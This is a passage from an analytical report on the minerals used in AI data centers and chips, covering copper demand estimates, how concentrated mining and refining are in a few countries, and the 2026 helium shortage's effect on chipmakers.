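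Design changes could also reduce copper use. S&P Global expects a switch from copper to optical fiber between racks to save 4 to 5 tons of copper per megawatt. Raising the voltage could save far more. Adio (2026), summarizing a forecast by the consultancy CRU, cites industry analysis that moving from 415 volts of alternating current to 800 volts of direct current could cut total copper needs by about 45 percent. An estimate based on today's equipment could therefore be far too high for a site that opens in 2030.

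Some published figures for copper use in data centers are wrong. NVIDIA's *800 V HVDC Architecture Will Power the Next Generation of AI Factories* put the copper in the rack busbars of a one-gigawatt site at up to half a million tons. A reader on the company's forum calculated that, at 200 kilograms per megawatt, the busbars would weigh 200 tons, or 1/2,500 of that figure. A reply suggested that the company had meant half a million pounds, and NVIDIA now gives the figure as 200,000 kilograms. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to boost AI server racks to megawatt scale* repeated the 500,000 tons and added that this was nearly half of US copper output in 2024.

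The Copper Development Association, an industry group, says that a conventional data center might use 5,000 to 15,000 tons of copper and an AI data center up to 50,000, but it doesn't say how large these sites are. If they use as much copper per megawatt as Microsoft's Chicago data center, even 5,000 tons implies a site of about 185 MW, more than twice the size of Microsoft's. Fox Business' *Amazon digs deep for AI gold* nonetheless repeated the range of 5,000 to 15,000 tons as the average for all data centers.

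S&P Global's study is the most detailed of these sources, but its funders include the copper producers BHP, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan, as well as Google, which buys copper. S&P Global says the analysis is its own. The study's estimate of 39 tons per megawatt is probably closer to the top of the plausible range for new AI sites than to the middle.

### The copper in a one-gigawatt site

World demand for refined copper is about 28 million tons a year. Output is almost the same, since the International Copper Study Group expects a shortfall of only about 150,000 tons in 2026. With S&P Global's figure, the share that goes into one site is:

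1,000 MW × 39 tons per MW = 39,000 tons

39,000 ÷ 28,000,000 = 0.14 percent

The 39,000 tons equal about 12 hours of world output, and the builder needs them once, over several years of construction. The share would be 0.015 percent using Macquarie's estimate of 4.2 tons per megawatt and 0.24 percent using Schneider's 66 tons, a sixteenfold difference. Almost a fifth of refined copper comes from scrap, so the 39,000 tons would be a larger share of newly mined copper alone, about 0.17 percent.

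A single data center has little effect on the copper market, but S&P Global expects the world to add up to 30 gigawatts of data centers a year through 2030. At 39 tons of copper per megawatt, adding 30 gigawatts would take about 1.2 million tons a year, or 4 percent of today's output.

### Data centers' share of world demand

The best-known estimates covering several minerals come from the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). According to The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, which cites them, new data centers in 2030 will need 512,000 tons of copper and 75,000 tons of silicon, about 2 percent of world demand for each. They will also account for 3 percent of world demand for rare earths and 11 percent for gallium.

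These percentages are demand in 2030 divided by the world's total demand in 2024. Since the total will grow, the real shares in 2030 should be lower. If copper demand grows as S&P Global projects, from 28 million tons in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, the IEA's 512,000 tons would be about 1.6 percent of the 2030 total.

The estimates also depend on how fast data centers grow. In the IEA's main scenario, they use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2024. *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the same report, sets out three alternatives with faster or slower growth. The 2026 update raised the main scenario's figure only slightly, to 950 terawatt-hours, so the electricity forecast on which the mineral estimates are based is still current.

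The silicon and gallium figures look too high if they refer only to chips. At 13 grams per card, 75,000 tons of silicon would be enough for almost 6 billion A100s. The estimate must include either a lot of silicon used outside chips, perhaps in alloys and electrical steel, or very large manufacturing losses.

The IEA says that data centers "could" need "up to 10%" of today's gallium supply, a figure better read as a ceiling. Ten percent would be about 90 of the 900 tons produced in 2025, enough to cover more than 100 million wafers with the thin films used in power electronics. Each wafer holds thousands of transistors. Even if factories wasted nine-tenths of the metal, there would be at least one transistor for every watt of new data center capacity, and a single transistor can handle hundreds of watts.

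S&P Global puts data centers' copper demand at 1.1 million tons in 2025, 1.8 million in 2030 and 2.5 million in 2040, much higher than the IEA's total. S&P Global's totals appear to include the power plants and grid lines that serve data centers. Its study expects 36 gigawatts of new data centers in 2040, which would take 1.4 million tons at about 40 tons per megawatt. It separately estimates 1 million tons for the power infrastructure. The same calculation for 2030 gives about 1.1 million tons for the data centers themselves, still twice the IEA's figure.

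| Use of copper, by S&P Global's estimates | 2025 (million tons) | 2040 (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers, with their power supply | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Electric vehicles | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| Defense | about 0.3 | almost 1 |
| All uses | 28 | 42 |

Even on this generous count, data centers account for only a tenth of the growth in copper demand to 2040, while electric vehicles account for more than a quarter. Tom's Hardware likewise lists electric vehicles, solar and wind farms, and grid expansion as the biggest sources of new copper demand.

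### AI's part, and the power system's part

Data centers also run email, video streaming and company databases, so AI is responsible for only part of these totals. S&P Global expects AI training sites to account for 58 percent of data-center copper in 2030. Schön and colleagues cite a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that AI will use about 70 percent of data-center capacity by then. Multiplying the IEA's shares by 58 to 70 percent gives a rough estimate for AI alone.

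| Mineral | Data centers in 2030, as a share of 2024 world demand | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 2% | 1.2–1.4% |
| Silicon | 2% | 1.2–1.4% |
| Rare earths | 3% | 1.7–2.1% |
| Gallium | 11% | 6–8% |

The true range is wider. S&P Global's 58 percent leaves out AI that runs in ordinary cloud data centers. McKinsey's 70 percent describes all the capacity standing in 2030, but metal goes into new construction, which is more heavily devoted to AI. The calculation also assumes AI sites use every mineral in the same proportion as other sites. That probably overstates AI's share of rare earths, because AI relies less on disk drives, and understates its share of gallium.

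Wood Mackenzie estimates that on-site power equipment, such as generators and batteries, roughly doubles the base metals in a data center, and that grid reinforcement brings the total to three or four times the original amount. Much of the added metal is aluminum for overhead lines. For copper alone, S&P Global's 2040 figures imply that including the power system multiplies the amount by about 1.7, which would raise the one-gigawatt site's copper from 39,000 tons to about 65,000.

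The minerals in this outer layer depend on what utilities and developers build. Renewables will meet nearly half of the extra electricity demand from data centers over five years, according to the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this increases the need for refined silicon for solar cells, rare-earth magnets and copper for wind turbines, and graphite and lithium for grid storage. Gas plants at data centers need less copper than wind farms, but the IEA calculates that, for a reliable supply, developers must build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the site uses.

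Analysts have no agreed way to decide how much of this metal to attribute to data centers. A technology company may sign a contract for a wind farm that someone would have built anyway, and a new transmission line serves homes as well as servers. Forecasters who list the same wind farm under both "renewables" and "data centers" count its copper twice.

Construction forecasts are another source of error. Even with copper per megawatt held constant, S&P Global's scenarios for 2040 range from 1.7 to 2.7 million tons, and its main scenario assumes that power will always be available. In four sets of regional figures, mostly for 2024, Ansar and colleagues found that developers delivered only 38 to 70 percent of the expected capacity. They estimate that data-center construction used 100,000 to 150,000 tons of copper in 2023–2025, compared with S&P Global's 1.1 million for 2025 alone. Much of that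 gap arises because Ansar and colleagues list deliveries of about 4 gigawatts a year in selected markets, while S&P Global counts about 20 gigawatts worldwide.

### The copper market in 2025 and 2026

Copper, aluminum and tin prices rose by a third between January 2025 and April 2026, according to the IEA. *Copper* (2026), by the market data firm Kpler, reports that copper reached a record of nearly $14,500 a ton early in 2026 and stood at about $13,500 in mid-July. Kpler calls AI the new marginal buyer of copper, meaning that extra demand from AI helps set the price for everyone.

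This is plausible even though AI's share is small. CRU's forecast for 2026 implies that data centers will use about 175,000 tons more copper and aluminum than in 2025, about the size of the copper shortfall expected that year. But the change in supply was larger. The Copper Study Group had earlier forecast a surplus of over 200,000 tons for 2026, and Tom's Hardware attributes the tighter market partly to mine disruptions in Chile, Peru and Indonesia. Expectations may also have raised prices. Ansar and colleagues argue that traders have been responding to announced data centers, many of which will open years late or never.

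High copper prices are unlikely to deter data center builders. At $13,500 a ton, the copper in a one-gigawatt site costs about $530 million, while the whole site, with its chips, costs tens of billions. Copper makes up 10 to 15 percent of the price of transformers and power cables, so the increase affects utilities and cable buyers more than AI companies.

The IEA projects that existing and planned mines will fall 25 percent short of copper demand in 2035, down from the 30 percent shortfall it projected a year earlier. The gap shows how much supply and demand must adjust. Higher prices will bring in more scrap and new mines and persuade some buyers to use aluminum instead. Home's Reuters column *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect* argues that gallium and germanium are more likely than copper to delay data centers, because Western buyers have struggled to get either metal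 since China restricted exports in 2023.

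## Where the materials are mined and refined, and why in so few places

Buyers who lose a copper supplier can usually turn to another country, but gallium buyers who lose China have almost nowhere to go. Economists measure this difference with a concentration index, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each supplier's percentage share of the market and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

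The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with 100 equal suppliers scores 100. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

For minerals, analysts usually count each country as one supplier. In 2025 China produced 99.0 percent of the world's gallium, Russia 0.7 percent and Japan 0.3 percent:

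99.0² + 0.7² + 0.3² = 9,801 + 0.49 + 0.09 ≈ 9,802

Akimitsu, working from unrounded shares, gets 9,804. The three largest producers of refined copper were China with 48.3 percent, the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 9.7 percent and Chile with 5.9 percent:

48.3² + 9.7² + 5.9² = 2,333 + 94 + 35 = 2,462

Smaller producers bring the total to 2,584, and China's share alone accounts for nine-tenths of that.

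Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. A score of 9,800 is equivalent to about one supplier, and 2,600 to slightly fewer than four. Mined copper scores 1,206, or about eight suppliers. These equivalents can understate dependence on the largest supplier. Losing one of four equal copper-refining countries would remove a quarter of the world's refined supply, but losing China would remove almost half.

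A country can also have a high score without any one company setting the price. Several Chinese companies make gallium, and competition among them can keep it cheap. The risk is that the Chinese government can restrict all their exports at once.

### The leading producers

Most of the 2025 shares below come from the USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). The helium and quartz entries are rough estimates.

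| Material | Largest producer | Second | Third | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, low purity | China, 99% | Russia, 0.7% | Japan, 0.3% | 9,804 |
| Germanium, refined | China, share uncertain | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown |
| Silicon metal | China, 87% | Brazil, 4% | Norway, 3% | 7,590 |
| Tungsten, mined | China, 79% | Vietnam, 4% | Kazakhstan, 3% | 6,242 |
| Natural graphite, mined | China, 78% | Madagascar, 4% | Tanzania, 4% | 6,114 |
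| Cobalt, mined | Congo, 73% | Indonesia, 14% | Russia, 2% | 5,562 |
| Rare earths, mined | China, 69% | United States, 13% | Australia, 7% | 5,054 |
| Tantalum, mined | Congo, 52% | Rwanda, 16% | Nigeria, 16% | About 3,280 |
| Copper, refined | China, 48% | Congo, 10% | Chile, 6% | 2,584 |
| Copper, mined | Chile, 23% | Congo, 14% | Peru, 12% | 1,206 |
| Helium | United States, about 40% | Qatar, about a third | Russia or Algeria, depending on the year | About 2,700 or more |
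| High-purity quartz for crucibles | United States, most of it | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown |

Some of these figures are less certain than others. *Germanium* (Tolcin 2026) names China as the leading producer but gives no shares, because most producers don't publish their output. CSIS puts China's share at 68 percent in one passage and about 60 percent in another. *Silicon* (Schnebele 2026) leaves American production out of the world total to protect company secrets, so China's true share of silicon metal is a little below 87 percent. *Graphite (Natural)* (Stewart 2026) puts China's share at 82 percent in the text, but its production figures work out to 78 percent.

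China's lead extends well beyond the minerals used in AI hardware. In 2023 it was the largest producer of 39 of the 77 minerals in the USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries*. Between 2020 and 2025, the concentration index rose for gallium, mined cobalt and mined rare earths, but fell for tungsten, graphite and mined copper. Tungsten's index fell from 7,134 to 6,242, and new producers can still enter that market. Saloum (2026), in *Tungsten*, reports that Kazakhstan went from no output to third place in 2025, after a mine at Boguty began production.

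National shares also don't show who owns the mines. Stewart notes that Chinese companies have recently opened graphite mines in Mozambique and Tanzania. A Chinese company also appears to run a new plant in Indonesia that purifies graphite for batteries. These projects lower China's share, but they do less to reduce buyers' dependence on Chinese companies.

### Reserves, mines and refineries

Governments can build more refineries if the ore is widespread and only refining is concentrated, but if the ore lies in one country, the others can do little about it. To find out which is the case, Akimitsu calculated the index for reserves, production and refining, using data available in July 2026.

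| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | About 3,790 (corrected) | 5,054 | 8,100 |
| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | Not measured |

For all four minerals with figures for reserves, mining and processing, geographic concentration rises at each stage. China has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves, mines 78 percent of the graphite and processes 93 percent. Brazil has almost a quarter of the reserves but mines less than 4 percent. Gallium and silicon have no reserve figures because their raw materials, bauxite and quartz, are so common. Akimitsu concludes that industrial development, rather than geology, created the bottleneck.

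Akimitsu used 21 million tons for Brazil's rare-earth reserves, but the USGS cut that estimate to 11 million tons in May, according to its *Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). This correction raises China's share of world reserves from 52 to 59 percent and the reserves index from 3,394 to about 3,790. Reserves are still less concentrated than mining, but the gap is smaller.

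The refining scores for graphite, cobalt and rare earths are also incomplete. Each is just China's share squared (for cobalt, 79² = 6,241). Including the other refining countries could only raise the scores, so the order of the stages would not change. The Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* supports the 79 percent figure for cobalt, but IISD (2026) gives 88.5 percent for 2024, which would put the score above 7,800. IISD's world total is about 30 percent smaller than the Cobalt Institute's, so the two are probably not counting the same products.

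Akimitsu treats cobalt as the one exception, because the ore itself is concentrated in one country. Congo has half the world's cobalt reserves and mines 73 percent of the world's cobalt. China has only 1.3 percent of reserves, so its refineries depend on imported material. More refineries elsewhere would reduce dependence on China but not on Congo.

Tungsten and rare-earth reserves are even more concentrated than cobalt's by the same index. In all three cases, one country has at least half the known reserves. China has both the ore and most of the later production of tungsten and rare earths, whereas Congo and China each control a different stage of cobalt production.

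The reserve data also have large gaps. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) gives no reserve figures for Myanmar or Thailand, which together mined about 47,000 tons in 2025. *Tantalum* (Friedline, 2026) gives none for Congo, Rwanda or Nigeria, which together mine more than four-fifths of the world's tantalum. Treating the rare earths as a single mineral also obscures where each one comes from. Most deposits contain mainly light rare earths such as cerium and neodymium, while much of the world's dysprosium and terbium, heavy rare earths that help magnets withstand heat, comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar.

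Tantalum seems to follow the same pattern as the other materials, although nobody has calculated a refining index for it. China mines about 3 percent of the world's tantalum, but Friedline reports that it supplied 47 percent of US imports of tantalum metal and powder in 2021–2024.

### How the concentration arose

Gallium production is concentrated partly because gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina, so a country's potential output depends on how much bauxite it refines. Guinea has the largest bauxite reserves, but CSIS found that 81.5 percent of its exports in 2022 went to China for refining.

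Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. A rough calculation suggests that the return is too uncertain for most managers to add a complicated chemical process to a large plant. A refinery that makes a million tons of alumina a year uses about 2 million tons of bauxite, which contains around 100 tons of gallium. If the refinery recovered a third of that, it would have 33 tons to sell, worth about $19 million at the 2025 American import price, compared with several hundred million dollars for its alumina. Those 33 tons would also exceed what American industry uses in a year, so selling them could push the price down sharply.

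Germanium and several other minor metals depend in a similar way on zinc, copper and lead smelting, which has also shifted to China. According to the IEA, China has accounted for over 90 percent of the growth in copper smelting since 2005, and its share of world capacity has risen from about 15 percent to 50 percent. Smelters normally charge mining companies a fee to process their ore. So many smelters now compete for so little ore that the benchmark fee for copper fell to zero in 2026. Smelters outside China are running at less than 70 percent of capacity, so some may close.

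Cheap electricity matters most for silicon. Smelting a ton of silicon metal takes roughly 12 megawatt-hours, so every extra $10 per megawatt-hour adds about $120 to the cost, or 4 percent of the metal's average American price in 2025. Akimitsu reports that Western smelters closed when power prices rose. Schnebele reports that German output fell from 29,000 tons in 2024 to 13,000 in 2025, and Iceland's from 28,000 to 16,000. Electricity was probably not the only cause, because China's output also fell, by about a sixth. Schnebele attributes the low silicon prices in 2025 to oversupply, weak demand and large stocks of polysilicon.

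Government support and weak environmental rules have helped Chinese refiners too. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* describes Chinese subsidies for the industry and distorted prices. CSIS argues that lower environmental and social standards keep germanium refining cheap in China. Rare-earth refining is especially dirty because it uses large amounts of acid and the ore often contains radioactive thorium. The Mountain Pass mine in California dominated world rare-earth production for decades, but mining there stopped in 2002 after wastewater spills and years of cheap Chinese competition.

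Low prices seem to have driven out most gallium producers outside China. Schnebele reports that Kazakhstan stopped primary production in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016, but doesn't say why. Akimitsu plausibly attributes all three exits to cheaper Chinese gallium, but gives no plant-level evidence. Closing made sense for each company, though it left buyers with a single major source. Ukraine probably stopped in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion, so price may have had little to do with it.

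Chinese producers could still respond to new competition by making more gallium. They can produce 1.6 million kilograms a year but made only 900,000 in 2025. Their unused capacity is more than five times the capacity of all other countries combined, including plants that have stopped production. Anyone who invests in a new plant therefore risks Chinese companies flooding the market soon after it opens.

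Once refineries cluster in a country, their customers have reason to locate there too. The Congressional Research Service puts China's share of rare-earth magnet production at about 94 percent. A refinery elsewhere can sell its output to China, but the magnet buyer still depends on Chinese factories. Akimitsu argues that Chinese companies have also learned from two decades of production how to lower their costs in ways that a newcomer cannot quickly copy.

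No one can reliably say how much each cause contributed. Still, the IEA finds that new refining projects outside the dominant country cost about 50 percent more to operate on average, mainly because of raw materials and energy. This suggests that subsidies and lax rules are not the whole explanation.

### How long it would take to rebuild

The location of gallium, silicon and graphite processing depends largely on where plants were built rather than where deposits were found, but other countries could not necessarily build replacements quickly. Akimitsu cites estimates that a new mine takes a decade or more from discovery to first production, including four to five years of construction. A refinery doesn't require finding a new deposit, but its owners must secure ore, permits, power and customers before they can borrow money.

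Gallium production should be among the quickest to rebuild, because existing alumina refineries can add recovery equipment. Metals that need several difficult stages of separation will take longer. The rare earths, for example, are so chemically alike that refiners usually pass them through hundreds of tanks in sequence, each separating them only slightly. Getting the sequence to produce the right purity takes experienced engineers. China banned exports of its rare-earth processing technology in 2023, which made that expertise harder to obtain.

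Specialized equipment is another obstacle. The IEA reports that only a handful of companies outside China make key equipment for battery-grade graphite. For one process that improves rare-earth magnets, only one supplier outside China sells the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

A company with money and a suitable building can still fail at refining. Schnebele describes an American polysilicon plant whose owner announced at the end of 2024 that it would stop production because it could not meet its customer's requirements for quality and volume.

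This difficulty also protects some producers outside China. Companies in Germany, the United States and Japan still make most of the polysilicon pure enough for chips. China has abundant silicon metal and cheap power, but its companies have had trouble matching that purity consistently and winning chipmakers' approval. CSIS puts China's share of the polysilicon needed for semiconductors at 75 percent, but that figure fits the market for all polysilicon, most of which goes into solar panels.

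Rebuilding the American rare-earth industry has been slow and uneven. New owners reopened Mountain Pass about a decade after it closed, but prices fell and the company went bankrupt in 2015. The mine restarted a few years later, at first sending its concentrate to China for refining. Johnston estimates that American production of refined compounds and metals rose from 95 tons in 2022 to 8,900 tons in 2025, about a sixth of the 51,000 tons that American mines produced. Over the same period, exports of ores and compounds fell from 45,900 to 14,000 tons.

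A country can restore a refining industry in several years if it already has a mine and investors willing to accept losses. Starting with neither would take much longer. A chipmaker that loses a material cannot wait even several years, so a man-made bottleneck can constrain it as much as a geological one.

### Refining since 2023

In its 2026 outlook, the IEA found that refining had become slightly more concentrated for most minerals. The largest refining country's average share, excluding rare earths, rose from 70 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. The largest refiners, Indonesia for nickel and China for the other key energy minerals, supplied more than three-quarters of the growth in output. For graphite, nickel and manganese, they supplied nearly all of it.

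Rare earths were the main exception. New American projects and higher output in Malaysia modestly reduced concentration from a very high level, a decline the IEA attributes partly to government support. If China's share fell from 90 to 85 percent, the index would still be at least 7,225, higher than for any mineral in the mining column above.

### Quartz and helium

Production of some materials is concentrated outside China. The best-known source of quartz for the crucibles used to melt silicon is Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Industry estimates usually put its share of the world's supply of the purest natural quartz at 70 to 90 percent, but no government agency publishes reliable production figures.

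The quartz there crystallized deep underground roughly 380 million years ago from molten rock that contained very little water, which left the crystals with unusually few impurities. Companies still have to crush it, treat it with acid and remove other minerals, but they start with much better rock than most competitors, and this geological advantage largely explains why production is concentrated there. The concentration also leaves Chinese companies dependent on foreign suppliers, because they make most of the world's solar-grade silicon crystals and have relied on imported quartz for the inner layer of their best crucibles.

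The two companies that mine at Spruce Pine work in the same small district, and Hurricane Helene stopped both in September 2024. An index based on countries or companies misses this kind of risk, because having two firms would appear to offer some protection against the failure of one.

Helium forms as uranium and thorium in rock slowly decay. Some of it collects in the same underground traps as natural gas, and gas producers recover it as a by-product. The United States produces about 40 percent of the world's helium and Qatar about a third. Those two shares alone give a concentration index of roughly 2,700, close to that of refined copper.

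American producers benefit from gas fields that are unusually rich in helium. Qatar's gas contains only about 0.04 percent helium, which would normally be too little to recover. But Qatar's export plants cool enormous volumes of gas into liquid, and helium stays a gas at that temperature, so it collects in the leftover vapor. The plants are all in one industrial city, Ras Laffan, and the ships that carry their helium normally leave through the Strait of Hormuz.

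## What happens when a supply is cut: price, availability and the helium shortage of 2026

A concentration index measures how much of a supply one country could remove, but not how long buyers would last without it, whether they could buy elsewhere, or what they would have to stop making. Chipmakers faced these questions in 2026, when war shut the Qatari plants that had made about a third of the world's helium. Fabs had no good substitute for the gas. Prices jumped and some suppliers rationed their customers, but there is no sign that global chip production fell.

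### What a price rise does to the cost of a chip

An input's cost share is the fraction of a product's cost that the manufacturer spends on that input. If a product costs *C* to make and takes a quantity *x* of an input with price *p*:

cost share = (*p* × *x*) ÷ *C*

When the price rises by 1 percent, the manufacturer spends 1 percent more on the input. If the input has a 10 percent cost share, the whole product then costs 0.1 percent more. In general:

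percentage rise in unit cost = cost share × percentage rise in the input's price

Manufacturers often respond to a large price rise by using less of the input, and then the cost rises by less than this.

If a chip costs $1,000 to make and $1 of that goes to a particular material, the material's cost share is 0.1 percent. A tenfold rise in the material's price would add $9, or 0.9 percent, to the cost of making the chip.

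The table applies the same calculation to real inputs. The helium share comes from the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, as cited in TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026). The other shares come from the IEA, except the share for cars, which is worked backward from the IEA's estimate of the cost increase.

| Input and product | Cost share | Price change | Rise in the product's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
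| Example material in a chip | 0.1% | Tenfold | 0.9% |
| Helium in a processed wafer | Under 1% | Doubles | Under 1% |
| Rare earths in a car | About 0.05% | Triples | 0.1% |
| Copper in a transformer | 10–15% | Doubles | 10–15% |
| Rare earths in a permanent magnet | About 40% | Triples | About 80% |

A carmaker would barely notice a rare-earth price high enough to ruin a magnet maker. Akimitsu concludes that the danger for computing hardware is losing its mineral supply, since higher prices hardly matter. The gallium estimate by Nassar and colleagues is consistent with this, since lost output makes up most of the estimated damage.

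A manufacturer that can't buy $1 of material can't make the $1,000 chip that needs it. The IEA reports that after China restricted exports of seven heavy rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers slowed or temporarily stopped their factories because they lacked materials worth less than 1 percent of a vehicle's value.

A material's small share of total costs can also protect the buyer. When only some suppliers drop out, the others can sell to whoever pays most, and a chipmaker can easily pay several times the usual price for helium, while a balloon seller could not afford double. Chipmakers are therefore in serious trouble if nearly all of a supply disappears, as it could with gallium, or if what remains can't reach them in time, which was the worry with helium.

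### How the world lost Qatar's helium

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. In early March, Iranian drones struck Ras Laffan, where Qatar recovers its helium, and Qatar halted production, according to The Stack's *China's chipmakers are reportedly in triage mode*. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which stranded about 200 of the special containers used to ship helium. Phil Kornbluth, a consultant quoted in Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*, said repositioning and refilling them could take months. At the end of March, *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026) cited a *New York Times* report that a strike had damaged helium production lines and that rebuilding them could take years.

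TrendForce cites estimates that the shutdown removed 27 to 30 percent of world supply and raised spot prices, which buyers without a contract pay, by 40 to 100 percent within weeks.

Fabs did not feel the loss immediately because they had helium in storage and more on the way. "There is a tsunami coming, but it's still a thousand miles offshore," Kornbluth said. The rating agency Fitch said in a March 17 note, quoted in IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*, that the risk to chipmakers in Asia would grow if the shortage outlasted their inventories. The Stack reported that some chipmakers were already considering which production lines to prioritize if they ran low on helium, possibly by the end of April.

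Iran and the United States agreed to a ceasefire in early April, on condition of safe passage through the strait, but Qatar's exports did not recover. Russia, another of the largest producers, imposed temporary controls on helium exports in April to protect its domestic supply, St. John reports. China announced a temporary export ban on July 10. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interpreted this as a sign that Beijing expected the disruption to last. China still imports much of its helium (Li, 2026, *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist*), so the ban looks like an attempt to keep scarce gas at home rather than to put pressure on anyone.

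Contract prices rose more slowly than spot prices. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced in June that it would raise helium prices by an average of more than 30 percent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

Buyers in Asia turned to the United States. Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, found from customs data that by mid-July all three were importing more helium and similar gases from there than from any other country. Those buyers now depend on a different country. If Qatar's third of world output disappears and nobody else produces more, the American share would rise from about 40 percent to 60 percent. That share alone would contribute 3,600 to the market's concentration index, which totaled about 2,700 before the war.

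The US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials on October 23. Helium producers can now get more federal financing, and the government will monitor the market more closely, but neither step will add to the supply soon. The government also no longer has a stockpile to draw on. In 2013, Congress ordered the sale of the national helium reserve in Texas, and the industrial gas company Messer completed the purchase in 2024. In early November, about 30 percent of the world's supply was still cut off, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

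The closure of the strait also disrupted the supply of sulfur, and in this case the price did matter. The IEA reports that half of the world's seaborne sulfur trade passes through Hormuz. Refiners turn sulfur into sulfuric acid, which they use to process copper, cobalt, nickel and rare earths. China curbed its acid exports in May, and for some minerals acid overtook energy as the largest production cost. A fab can absorb a doubling in the price of helium, but a refinery whose largest cost is acid has to raise its prices or lose money when acid becomes more expensive.

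### How fabs kept running

Fabs use helium mainly to keep wafers at an even temperature during etching. Moses Chan, a physicist interviewed by Marketplace, said that neon could do the job but might cost 10,000 times as much. If he is right, neon would be unaffordable even if helium were only a small share of a wafer's cost. At a 1 percent share, the neon needed to replace it would cost a hundred times as much as the whole wafer does now.

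Taiwan seemed to be in the worst position. Qatar supplied nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. That category includes gases besides helium. TrendForce collected the figures below for South Korea, Japan and inventories from officials and the press in early April.

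| Importer | Share of imports from Qatar, 2025 | Reported inventory, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 88% (all rare gases) | More than two months at TSMC |
| South Korea | 65% | About four months of chip-grade helium |
| Japan | 37% | Enough to last until early May |

Outsiders had trouble finding out how much helium chipmakers held. One consultant thought they could store about six weeks' worth, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*. Suppliers cited by Firstpost said Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big South Korean memory makers, had four to six months' worth. The higher figures may include helium on order. Liquid helium is hard to store for long because it slowly warms and boils away, even in a well-insulated tank.

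Recycling made the inventories last longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium at its leading fabs. A fab that uses 100 units of helium a week and recovers 85 has to buy only 15. If 88 percent of its purchases came from Qatar, losing that supply would leave it about 13 units short each week, while a fab without recycling would be 88 short. Both fabs buy the same share of their helium from Qatar, and the one that recycles would still eventually have to stop most of its work if it found no replacement. But 13 units are much easier to replace than 88, and a full tank lasts more than six times as long with recycling. Raising recovery from 80 to 90 percent would halve a fab's purchases.

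Samsung and SK Hynix also signed new contracts, accepting higher prices for additional long-term supply from Linde and Air Products, which get most of their helium from the United States. TSMC said in April that it bought from several suppliers in different regions, held safety stock and expected no near-term effect on its operations (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Import shares like Taiwan's 88 percent reflect what buyers chose when Qatari gas was available, so they are a poor guide to what those buyers can get when it isn't.

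Suppliers rationed their helium. Some Japanese firms restricted sales, and Japan Helium redirected part of its overseas supply to Japan. Polar Semiconductor, a small chipmaker in Minnesota, said one of its three suppliers had limited its allocation. Nobody has published a full account of who went without. Much of the shortfall probably fell on laboratories, balloon sellers and other buyers with less money, because so much of the world's supply was missing and chipmakers were paying premiums.

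A Bloomberg analyst cited by Tom's Hardware suggested that a chipmaker short of helium might similarly favor AI chips because they earn more than other products. But making AI hardware also depends on helium. TrendForce reports claims that making stacked memory takes a lot of helium and that TSMC's packaging lines for AI processors are among the processes most sensitive to a shortage.

Fabs also depended on the region in other ways. Taiwan relies heavily on imported liquefied natural gas for electricity, and TSMC said in April that the government had secured enough gas through at least May. South Korea gets 90 percent of its bromine, which chipmakers use in forming circuits, from Israel. The South Korean government opened an inquiry into 14 chipmaking materials and types of equipment that came largely from the Middle East.

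### Whether chip output fell

Ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production (*The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*). He had predicted this in March, so he was judging his own forecast. Ten weeks was also too early for a real test, since some chipmakers were said to have inventories lasting four months or more.

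The later evidence is stronger. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported at the end of July that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad production disruptions. By then, all but the largest reported inventories would have run out without new deliveries. In November, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company closing a plant for lack of helium.

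Worldwide chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter, 24.1 percent more than in the second, according to *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026). These figures measure revenue, and prices for some chips and other components were rising fast in 2026, so the industry could have earned more while selling fewer chips.

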